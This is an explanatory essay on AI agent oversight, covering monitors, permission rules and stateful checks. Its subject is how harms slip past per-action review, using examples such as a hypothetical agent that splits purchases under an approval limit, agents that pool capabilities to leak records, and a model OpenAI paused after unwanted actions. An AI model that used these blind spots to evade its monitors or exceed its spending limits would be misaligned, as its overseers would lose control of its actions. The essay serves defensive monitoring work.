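# Detecting harm that only appears in aggregate across many individually acceptable AI agent actions

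## AI agents and how their actions are reviewed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. It might search a company's files, run code, send an email or pay a supplier. Most safeguards check these actions one at a time and block those that look dangerous. They can miss harms that arise only from a total, a combination, a sequence or a statistical pattern of actions, which a reviewer can find only by looking at many actions together. Banks that search for money laundering and financial market regulators have dealt with versions of this problem for much longer than AI developers have.

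### Agents, actions and trajectories

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a survey of how people use the company's Claude models, uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. A tool here is a function the model can call, for instance to run a program, query an outside service or send a message to another agent.

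*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "pay this supplier $950". The software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before taking its next step.

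An action is one step that affects something outside the agent, such as sending a message or making a payment. In practice, people often count tool calls instead, which are easy to log but also include harmless lookups. A trajectory is the ordered record of everything one agent did and observed in one run: its instructions, the text it wrote, the calls it made and the results it received. Some researchers call this a "trace".

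A reviewer cannot always see the full sequence of an agent's actions. Anthropic can follow a session in Claude Code, its own coding agent, from start to finish. Other businesses build their own agents on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of those agents' requests belong to the same session. In its survey, Anthropic therefore had to treat 998,481 tool calls from these agents as separate events and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer stretches of behaviour.

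### Rules, classifiers and prompts

Claude Code is a useful example of how the usual checks fit together because Anthropic documents their order. Permission rules, written by a user or an administrator, come first. They allow certain commands, forbid others, or require the agent to ask, and with a few exceptions no further check applies once a rule matches. If no rule matches, the software lets the agent read files and edit files in its working folder without asking. Any other action goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block it. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changing a live production system, mass-deleting cloud storage, and sending sensitive data to outsiders.

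Claude Code also has a manual mode, in which the user must approve most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97% of approval prompts, and in a controlled test people missed most of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught.

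Many other systems use simpler classifiers that filter the model's inputs or outputs and block anything they score as harmful, often one message at a time.

Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. It judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible. These are a model's estimates from partial information, and Anthropic could not see what reviews its customers ran downstream. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

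Per-action review means approving or blocking each action based on its own content and immediate context, without a record of what came before. A permission rule works exactly this way. A person who clicks through prompts does nearly the same, depending on how much of the session they remember.

Claude Code's classifier judges one pending action at a time, but it also reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, except read-only lookups. It can therefore enforce an instruction given an hour earlier, such as "don't push this code until I have looked at it". Anthropic warns that the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the transcript at every check, so an instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a permission rule.

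OpenAI ran into the limits of this approach in 2026, when it gave some of its staff access to a model built to work unattended for very long periods. The company paused that access after the model took unwanted actions that its existing tests had not anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to controls that check actions individually, blocking disallowed ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

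### A purchasing agent that stays under its limit

In a hypothetical example, a company gives an agent a payment account and the job of keeping its offices supplied. The only spending rule is that a manager must approve any purchase above $1,000. The agent makes 400 purchases of $950 each, spending $380,000 in total without needing a manager's approval.

The permission rule allows all 400 payments because each is for $950, below the $1,000 limit. A classifier that reads a single payment request finds a known supplier, plausible goods and a price within the limit. The manager is never prompted, and even if they were, they would see a request for $950 of office chairs, which is the kind of purchase the company set the agent up to make.

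The company in the example loses the same amount of money whatever the agent's motive. The agent might be splitting large orders to avoid the manager, or it might be reordering chairs every day because the stock list is out of date.

Lowering the limit does not help much. With a $900 limit, the manager would review all 400 purchases, along with every legitimate purchase between $900 and $1,000, but an agent that bought 400 items at $890 each would still spend $356,000 without review. The company cares about total spending, and a limit on each purchase lets the total grow for as long as the agent keeps buying.

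Claude Code counts the actions its classifier blocks, and after three in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. This is a sensible guard against an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but it doesn't count approved ones, so 400 approved purchases would leave the count at zero. A classifier with access to the session's history could in principle add up the purchases, but only if they all fell within one session and remained in the transcript, and if it were instructed to consider the total.

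### Monitors and their errors

A monitor is a system, separate from the agent, that reads the agent's activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Claude Code's classifier is one example. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more elaborate, layered system that starts with probes that read the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and finally human responders.

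Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the trajectory it reads, how often it gives a verdict, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. Whoever runs the monitor then picks a threshold, and any score at or above it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms.

Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful.

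Suppose that agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Those sound like good figures. The outcome looks like this:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Detector stays silent | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

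Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. The recall applies to a hundred actions and the false-positive rate to nearly a million, so even a small rate of error on the harmless side swamps the true alarms. In general:

share of alarms that are real = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing all 10,089 would take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour days, and would find 90 harmful actions. Better recall would barely change the workload, because a detector that caught all 100 harmful actions at the same false-positive rate would raise 10,099 alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

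The same arithmetic makes test results harder to interpret, because harm is far more common in the tests than in real traffic. One part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has 582 harmful trajectories and 583 harmless ones. They report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, reasoning that whoever deploys a monitor can handle only a limited number of false alarms. On that test set, about nine in ten alarms from a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would be correct. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms would be correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a popular summary of accuracy, because it also changes with the share of harmful cases.

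Claude Code's classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. The available figures are for the classifier as it stood in March 2026, when it ran on an older model. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let some dangerous actions back through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

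If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the worked case, those rates would give 83 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones per million actions, so roughly 1 alarm in 50 would be real. That ratio is workable in Claude Code because most of its false alarms never reach a person. The software blocks the action and tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The ratio would be much less workable in a system where people had to investigate every alarm.

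The recall figure also doesn't measure whether a classifier would catch harm like the purchasing agent's, because each of the 52 test cases is a single action that somebody had judged dangerous. No $950 purchase would qualify as a test case, so a classifier could have perfect recall and still allow all 400 purchases.

### Why volume matters now

When AI systems answered one question at a time, people could in principle read most of what they did. Agents now work for hours without supervision, and one person may have several running at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human. In May, the agents' total running time had still been below the staff's total working time. Even if those researchers gave up all their other work, they could not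 watch everything their agents did as it happened. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes the same problem among users of Claude Code, where a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

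## What makes a harm aggregate

The purchasing agent's 400 payments are an aggregate harm: each one passes a reasonable check, and together they break a requirement that the company cares about. To state this exactly, let T = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) be the sequence of actions. Let C(a) be true when action a passes the action-level check, and let V be a requirement on the whole sequence, such as "spend no more than $100,000 on supplies this year". A harm is aggregate when

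C(aᵢ) is true for every action aᵢ in T, and T violates V.

The definition is useful only when C is a reasonable per-action review, which depends largely on what C is allowed to read. If C could read the whole history, it could reject any action that would push the sequence into violating V, and no aggregate harm would get through. At the other extreme, if C approved everything, every harm would count as aggregate.

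### Stewart's account of non-closure

Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* (2026), uses the term "ethical non-closure" for cases where individually acceptable actions are unacceptable in combination. In mathematics, a set is closed under an operation if combining its members always gives another member of the set. Even numbers are closed under addition, but odd numbers are not, since 3 + 5 = 8. Acceptable actions are like the odd numbers in this respect.

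Stewart describes three conditions under which checking single actions may be enough:

- Observability: when an action occurs, the auditor can see everything that decides whether it complies. An agent with a memory can break this condition. Its recommendation may look fine on the visible inputs but rest on a profile that it inferred from months of earlier conversations.
- Decomposability: the list of pass and fail verdicts settles whether the whole sequence is acceptable, without any need to know what the actions were or in what order they came.
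- Monotonicity: adding a passing action to an acceptable sequence always leaves it acceptable.

The argument is conceptual. Stewart offers the conditions as overlapping heuristics and gives no proofs or experiments.

Monotonicity matters most. An empty sequence violates nothing, so if no passing action could turn an acceptable sequence into a violation, a sequence of passing actions would stay acceptable at any length. Every aggregate harm must therefore include a first action that turns an acceptable sequence into a violation. If an agent with a $100,000 budget makes purchases of $950 each, that action is the 106th purchase, which raises the total from $99,750 to $100,700. A reviewer who looks only at that purchase cannot tell it from the 105th.

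Stewart accepts per-action review in some cases. For example, a spam filter can safely judge one email at a time if it keeps no memory and doesn't affect later emails.

### A hiring process that passes at every stage

Stewart's clearest example is a hiring process with three stages. The requirement is that the selection rate for a protected group be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. Stewart uses this threshold only for the arithmetic, since critics dispute its value as a legal test of discrimination. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the figures work out as follows:

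| Stage | Majority pass rate | Majority remaining | Protected group pass rate | Protected group remaining | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screening | 90% | 900 | 72% | 720 | 0.80 |
| Skills assessment | 80% | 720 | 64% | 461 | 0.80 |
| Interview | 64% | 461 | 51% | 235 | 0.80 |
| Whole process | 46% | 461 | 24% | 235 | 0.51 |

Each stage meets the standard when its ratio is rounded to two decimal places, but the whole process falls far short of it. Each stage selects only from people who passed the previous one, so the ratios multiply to about 0.51 (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80).

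The example also shows why decomposability fails. If every stage had a ratio of 0.95, all three would again pass, but this time the overall ratio would be 0.86, which meets the standard. No rule based only on the verdicts can distinguish the two processes, though an auditor who kept the ratios could multiply them to get the overall ratio.

A stricter check at each stage would work too. Three stages that each keep a ratio of at least 0.93 guarantee an overall ratio of at least 0.80. Stewart says the thesis would need revision if action-level measures could provably limit the disparity over a whole trajectory, and this check does that for three stages. But the guarantee depends on knowing the number of stages in advance, and an agent often decides how many steps to take as it works. Over 20 stages, a ratio of 0.93 at each would allow the overall ratio to fall to 0.23.

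### Five kinds of aggregate harm

The simplest kind of aggregate harm occurs when a sum crosses a threshold, as with the purchases. Similarly, it is fine for an agent to send a customer one polite payment reminder, but sending sixty in a day is harassment.

Other harms arise when separate capabilities combine. Suppose that one agent can read customer records but cannot publish anything, while another can publish to the company's website but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that if a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities at once, two agents that each hold one of them are safe separately and unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known of such effects, and that the counterexample used in the proof is deliberately minimal. Spera also found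 that 42.6% of 900 tool-use trajectories from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results together, but this figure doesn't measure how often such steps cause harm.

Facts can combine in the same way. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 computer tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own. In one, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. To check that no single screen revealed the danger, the researchers showed a model individual screens from harmful and harmless versions of the tasks. The model could not reliably tell them apart in any of 600 tests, though it usually could when it saw all the screens from a task.

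General-purpose models from several developers, most of them Chinese, took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge but often failed to act on it when they had to connect the facts themselves. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but in three of the five configurations this was partly because they left much of the work undone, even on harmless versions of the tasks.

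Sometimes the harm depends on the order of the actions. An agent that backs up a folder and then deletes it still has a copy, but if it takes the same two permitted actions in reverse, the backup may replace the last good copy with an empty one. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, measured how often harm came from a series of individually plausible actions rather than one obviously unsafe command. Across models, this happened in 5.7% to 37.6% of runs, with an average of 21.0%. These figures include sequences in which the order makes no difference, and they come from test tasks rather than everyday work.

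Harm can also arise from interaction between agents. Two companies' agents might compete for a scarce part, each instructed to bid 5% above the best rival offer. Every bid is close to the going price, but because each agent keeps responding to the other, the price more than doubles after 15 bids.

Finally, some harms are visible only in statistics. Stewart cites Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Its cost predictions were accurate, and nothing in a single prediction looked wrong. But across many patients, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than others with the same risk score. Predicting health instead of cost would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the algorithm was designed to predict the wrong thing, Stewart does not present this as a pure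 case of non-closure, but it does show that a reviewer may need to see many decisions to find a fault that affects all of them.

### Misjudged actions and delayed effects

Some harms that get past per-action review are not aggregate. Suppose the purchasing agent pays $950 to a fraudster posing as a supplier, and the classifier approves the payment. The company would lose that money even if the agent made no other payments. The classifier misjudged one harmful action, and a better check on that action, such as verifying the supplier's bank details, could have caught it.

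The hot-tub booking is a borderline case. It would endanger Mei on its own, but a reviewer could not recognize the danger from the booking page without the fact on her client record.

Delay alone does not make a harm aggregate. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of a dose of radiation that causes a fatal cancer many years later. One act does all the harm, so the investigator needs a longer follow-up rather than a larger set of acts. Stewart lists "harm deferral" as one way non-closure arises, and gives the example of a financial adviser whose recommendations are each reasonable but together build up an unacceptable risk. That case is aggregate because the risk lies in the combined portfolio, whenever the losses occur.

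### Parfit's harmless torturers

Philosophers disagree about whether each action in an aggregate harm does a little harm of its own. If it does, a reviewer might be able to find that harm without looking at the other actions. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes the general problem, in which people could prevent serious harm if enough of them chose differently, yet one person's choice does not seem to make any difference.

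Parfit's best-known case begins with a thousand torturers who have one victim each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but is in severe pain by the end. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

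Parfit works through the puzzle with a parallel case, in which many people each give a little water to a crowd of thirsty men. Applied to the torturers, the premises are these:

1. One press makes no difference that a victim could notice.
2. Pain cannot become worse unless the person in pain could notice a difference.
3. "At least as bad as" is transitive: if pain X is at least as bad as pain Y, and Y is at least as bad as Z, then X is at least as bad as Z.
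4. After a thousand presses, the victim's pain is far worse than it was at the start.

These premises cannot all be true. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the pain before each press is at least as bad as the pain after it. Premise 3 links the thousand steps, so the mild pain at the start must be at least as bad as the severe pain at the end, which contradicts premise 4.

Parfit rejects premise 2 and holds that pain can worsen by an amount too small to notice. On this view, each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, and the total equals the suffering one torturer used to inflict on one person. But Parfit prefers an explanation that does not depend on unnoticeable pain. He argues that pressing the button is wrong, even if it does no harm by itself, when it belongs to a set of presses that together cause severe pain.

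Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, finds this account incomplete because it does not settle which acts belong to the set. A torturer whose button press made no difference can ask why that press counts as part of what caused the pain. Anyone building a monitor faces a practical version of this question when deciding whose actions to add together.

### Must some act make a difference?

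Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that Parfit's case is impossible as described. He imagines asking a victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting of a machine that starts at zero. The victim answers no at zero and yes at a thousand. If every setting felt the same as the one before, the answer would still be no at a thousand. So the victim must feel a difference at some setting, even if it is slight and hard to detect by comparing neighbouring settings directly.

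On this view, some acts trigger harm, but people usually don't know whether theirs will. Kagan's example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens for every 25 sold. A shopper has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. In general, if n acts together cause a harm of size B and each is equally likely to be the trigger, each carries an expected harm of B/n.

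Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 that there may be no precise trigger. Overfishing can ruin a village's fish stock without any particular fish marking the boundary between a healthy stock and a failing one. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post that quotes this reply, counters that only the word "healthy" is vague. Near the boundary, removing each fish, or every few fish, leaves the stock a little less able to recover. Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024) concludes that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, but that people may be unable to perceive when it is crossed. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold need not do any morally relevant harm.

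*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) avoids having to locate the threshold. Its example uses a machine with settings from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (horrible pain) and two lotteries. The first lottery picks a setting from 0 to 999 at random, and the second always gives the setting one higher. If no single step makes the victim worse off, then switching from the first lottery to the second cannot leave the victim worse off, whichever number comes up. But settings 1 to 999 are equally likely in both lotteries, so the switch only replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of no pain with a 1-in-1,000 chance of horrible pain, which is clearly worse. So nobody can consistently hold both that no step makes the victim worse off and that an act is permissible whenever it is certain to leave the victim no worse off.

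This is a strong argument against the idea that the torturers' presses are all harmless. It does not show that each press causes an equal share of the harm. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) shows that an act's expected effect can be far below the average. He imagines a man, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One extra sale has almost no chance of taking him past 18,000, so its expected effect on production is close to zero.

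*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) answers that if such a buffer is larger than anything the relevant people could do together, their combined choices make no difference, just as each individual's choice makes none. If the buffer isn't that large, nobody has good reason to be so confident that it will hold.

### Charging each action its share of the harm

Kagan's reasoning suggests a serious objection to the definition of aggregate harm. Perhaps a reviewer could estimate each action's expected share of the harm and approve only actions whose benefits exceed it. Per-action review would then be enough, and the harms that now escape it would only show that reviewers had underestimated those shares.

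The proposal works when harms simply add up. Suppose each gram of a pollutant does $2 of damage, whatever else is in the water. A reviewer can approve a discharge whenever it is worth more than $2 a gram to the factory. The total benefit will then exceed the total damage, however many factories there are, and the reviewer needs no record of earlier discharges.

The damage from one action can depend on other actions. In an example from *Agentive permissions in multiagent systems*, a factory dumps 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die only if a second factory dumps more than 40. The first factory's 60 grams may therefore do no damage or help kill all the fish.

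Assigning each action the average harm can account for this uncertainty while nobody knows the total, as it does for Kagan's shopper. Kagan accepts that the expected harm changes once the total is known. If the shopper learns that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day, the butcher will order two crates whether or not the shopper buys one, so the expected harm of the purchase is zero. A company's payment records contain this kind of information, since they show that the 106th purchase is the first to exceed the budget.

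A fixed charge for the harm of each action can badly underestimate the total, as Budolfson's T-shirt example shows. At normal sales, the charge for one order is almost zero. Suppose an agent places 4,001 orders in a month when other customers buy at least 14,000 shirts. Sales are then certain to pass 18,000, so Richard will print 5,000 extra shirts. But the charges for the agent's orders still add up to almost nothing, because the reviewer calculated each one as if sales were normal.

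When harm comes from a combination of actions, it is hard to divide among them. Suppose reading the customer records and publishing to the website are each harmless alone but together cause $100,000 of harm. If the reviewer charges each action for the harm it does alone, the total is zero. If the reviewer charges each for the harm it adds once the other has happened, the total is $200,000. Splitting the harm equally gives the right total for the pair, but it also charges $50,000 to every agent that reads the records and publishes nothing. Fixed charges for each action can match the harm of every possible set of actions only if the harm of each set equals the sum of what its members would do alone.

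The opposite problem arises when either of two acts would have been enough. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so counting only the difference each one makes gives a total harm of zero, even though someone died. Dividing the harm equally between the shooters would correct the total, but equal shares can lead to bad decisions. Parfit imagines that four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person who joined them would get credit for 20 lives, so someone deciding by equal shares would join rather than save ten other people elsewhere, and those ten would die.

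Even a correct average can be too blunt to guide decisions about single actions. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who rarely drives but sometimes goes hiking in the woods. If two of their trips produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure, any penalty per trip must treat them alike. A penalty high enough to rule out Ms. Lavish's drive also rules out Ms. Green's. Similarly, a penalty that stops the purchasing agent from buying a 400th unnecessary chair would also stop it from buying the first chair that somebody needs.

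A defender of the proposal can let the charge depend on what has already happened, so that the 106th purchase gets a higher charge than the 105th. That would give the right answer, but the reviewer would need a running total of the purchases and, for the leak, a record of who had already read the records. Such a reviewer is a stateful monitor, so the proposal is no longer a defense of per-action review.

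## What can be checked from one action, one trajectory or many

Without a running total, no reviewer, whether a rule, a person or an AI model, could tell the purchasing agent's 106th purchase from its 105th. More careful review would not help, because the two requests are identical.

### Two histories that look the same

Suppose the action under review, a, is acceptable after history h₀ but completes a harm after history h₁. The reviewer's view, v(h, a), is everything the reviewer reads before deciding, and the verdict is a function f of that view.

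1. Suppose the two views are the same: v(h₀, a) = v(h₁, a).
2. The verdict depends only on the view, so f gives the same verdict in both cases.
3. The right verdict is to approve a after h₀ and to block it after h₁.
4. Whichever verdict f gives, it is therefore wrong after one of the two histories.

In the purchasing example, h₀ contains 104 earlier purchases, h₁ contains 105, and a is one more order of chairs for $950.

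The proof's conclusion also holds for a reviewer that decides at random. If the reviewer blocks with probability p, it wrongly blocks the harmless case with probability p and misses the harmful one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is.

Often the views are similar rather than identical. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a classical inequality to show how much a reviewer can gain from the difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the harmful cases that the reviewer blocks and the harmless cases that it approves. A coin toss scores 50%. For any reviewer,

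balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½D,

where D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between how often any set of views occurs in harmful cases and how often it occurs in harmless ones. Suppose that an unfamiliar delivery address appears in 30% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, and that nothing else differs. Then D is 0.2, and no reviewer can score above 60%.

Real monitors can score well below this ceiling. Xu tested nine models, ranging up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. An assistant serving several customers was asked for a personal detail, and each model had to judge whether the answer came from the right customer's records. When the right and wrong answers were equally plausible, D was 0 and the models scored about 50%, the best possible. When the wrong answer was obviously the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as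 a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% but the models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, telling the models what to look for raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Better models and instructions can close this kind of gap without raising the ceiling itself.

### Stricter limits and more context

Making the reviewer stricter doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer that sees only one request at a time can't block the 106th purchase without also blocking the first, which looks the same. If the agent requests 400 purchases and the budget covers 105, approving everything lets through 295 too many, while blocking everything stops 105 that the company wanted. Approving one request in four at random would keep spending to $95,000 on average, but it would turn down three-quarters of the early purchases, and spending would still rise if the agent made more requests.

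Giving the reviewer more context helps only if the context includes a fact that differs between the two histories. The total spent so far differs between the 105th purchase and the 106th, but the supplier's rating and the agent's reason for wanting chairs may be the same at both.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested whether knowing the source of an instruction helps a judge identify unauthorised tool calls. The test used 123 pairs of identically worded calls. In each pair, one call was instructed by the user and the other by an untrusted tool's output, so a judge that read only the calls would score 50% by design. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters picked out the unauthorised call 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion scored 50%. A reviewer therefore needs to see the deciding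 fact and be capable of using it.

Sometimes the fact that determines whether an action is acceptable does not exist when someone writes the rule. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent learns the right recipient and amount only by reading the transaction history. A fixed rule on tools and amounts that allows the right transfer must also allow many wrong ones, while a rule that can refer to the transaction history the agent read could allow only the right one.

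A reviewer can rely on a record kept elsewhere. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed call against facts such as the current state of a company's database, earlier actions and previous authorisations. A purchasing reviewer could likewise check the balance of the payment account. This would work only because the balance is a record of earlier payments, so a reviewer that relies on it is no longer doing per-action review, even if the bank keeps the record.

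Two experiments tested systems that approve actions without a record of earlier ones. The *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares the same approval system with and without a history. In a test of repeated abuse, each request was valid by itself, so the version without a history approved all 500. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a list of permitted actions with no memory let the system reach a forbidden state in 33 of 48 test cases in which the agent had drifted from its task. Both tests used cases built to need a history, so neither figure is an estimate of how often per-action review fails in ordinary use.

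### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Once a monitor has a memory, the question is which requirements it can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, answered this for monitors that watch the steps of one run and stop the run before it breaks a rule. A run is one execution of a system, which for a single agent is its trajectory. The monitor can remember earlier steps, but it knows nothing about future steps or other possible runs. Any rule that it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

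- Each run either satisfies the rule or breaks it, regardless of what happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. The monitor cannot wait for a remedy, because the run might end before the remedy comes.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps, since the monitor has to act at some particular step.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. One of Schneider's examples is "never send a message after reading a file". The monitor only needs to keep track of whether the agent has read a file. It allows a message before the first read and blocks the same message afterwards.

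"Every customer who pays eventually gets the service" is not a safety property, because the service might still come no matter how long the customer has waited. After the seller takes the money, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

"Total spending never exceeds B" is a safety property. A run breaks it at the first purchase that takes the total above B, and a later refund does not change the fact that the total was once too high. The monitor keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. When the agent proposes a purchase that costs c, the monitor applies this rule:

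if S + c ≤ B, approve the purchase and add c to S; otherwise, block it and leave S unchanged.

The total starts no higher than B, and each approval leaves it no higher than B, so no sequence of requests can push it above the limit. The monitor also never blocks a purchase in a run that would have stayed within budget. With a budget of $100,000, it approves 105 purchases of $950, blocks the 106th, and would still allow an order for $250.

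So a company can prevent this kind of additive harm exactly with a monitor that stores only one number. As Ray points out, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs one total per recipient per day. Ray also proves a version of Schneider's result for agents whose actions cannot be undone. A monitor that approves or blocks each action in advance can enforce a rule perfectly, without interfering with compliant runs, only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor has enough memory to recognise violations.

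Those guarantees hold only if the facts the monitor uses are correct. Adding up payments is easy, but enforcing a rule against emailing personal information to strangers depends on a model to classify what counts as personal, and that model can be wrong.

Schneider adds three practical conditions. First, the monitor must observe every relevant step. If it covers only one card, purchases on a second card will be missing from the total. Second, it must be able to stop each relevant step. No monitor can stop time, so this method cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a service. Third, the agent must not be able to alter the monitor's memory.

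The operator can choose what counts as a "run", since Schneider's analysis covers anything from one program to an entire system. A company could treat all its agents' actions as one run. A monitor with access to the combined log could then stop one agent from publishing customer records that another had read.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a cumulative limit on a live agent. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, handled a calendar whose owner had agreed to share only a limited amount of information. With no monitor, it shared too much in 22 of 60 runs. With a monitor that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose, it shared too much in 20 of 60, which is no clear improvement. With a monitor that tracked the total amount shared, it never shared too much, and that monitor blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. A second model,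 Gemma-4, never shared too much even without a monitor, so how often the problem arises depends heavily on the model.

### Secrecy as a relation between runs

Some requirements do not fit Schneider's first condition, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system would do in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named these requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all the runs it could produce.

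Secrecy is the standard example. In a case from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but must not reveal why the user is busy at other times. Consider two runs in which the user has exactly the same free slots:

| | Hidden reason for the busy slot | Slot the assistant offers |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | Ordinary meeting | 10 |
| Run B | Confidential interview | 11 |

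Both offers are fine by themselves, since the user is free in both slots. But the free slots were the same and the offers differed, so the choice depended on the hidden reason. A colleague who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from an offer of slot 11. The requirement is that for any two runs t and t′,

if the request and the free slots are the same in t and t′, the assistant's offer must be the same too.

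A single run can never break this rule, because a run always matches itself. A monitor that reads one run at a time therefore either flags nothing, and so misses every leak, or can raise false alarms.

A monitor cannot detect the leak from a single run. Suppose a second assistant picks between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a coin. It leaks nothing, but it can produce exactly the same Run B as the leaky assistant. This is the problem of the two histories again, except that here the monitor cannot tell which assistant produced the run even though it has the whole trajectory.

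Pandey and colleagues tested nine AI models on cases like this. When the models judged the actions one at a time, eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in 3 trials but also blocked a harmless version in 1. When the same models were given both runs, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

A monitor needs to see the second run, because imagining it works poorly. In Xu's tests, models scored 50.4% when they imagined how the assistant would have answered if other customers' data had been different, and their imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Models scored 90.0% when Xu reran the request and told them how to compare the results.

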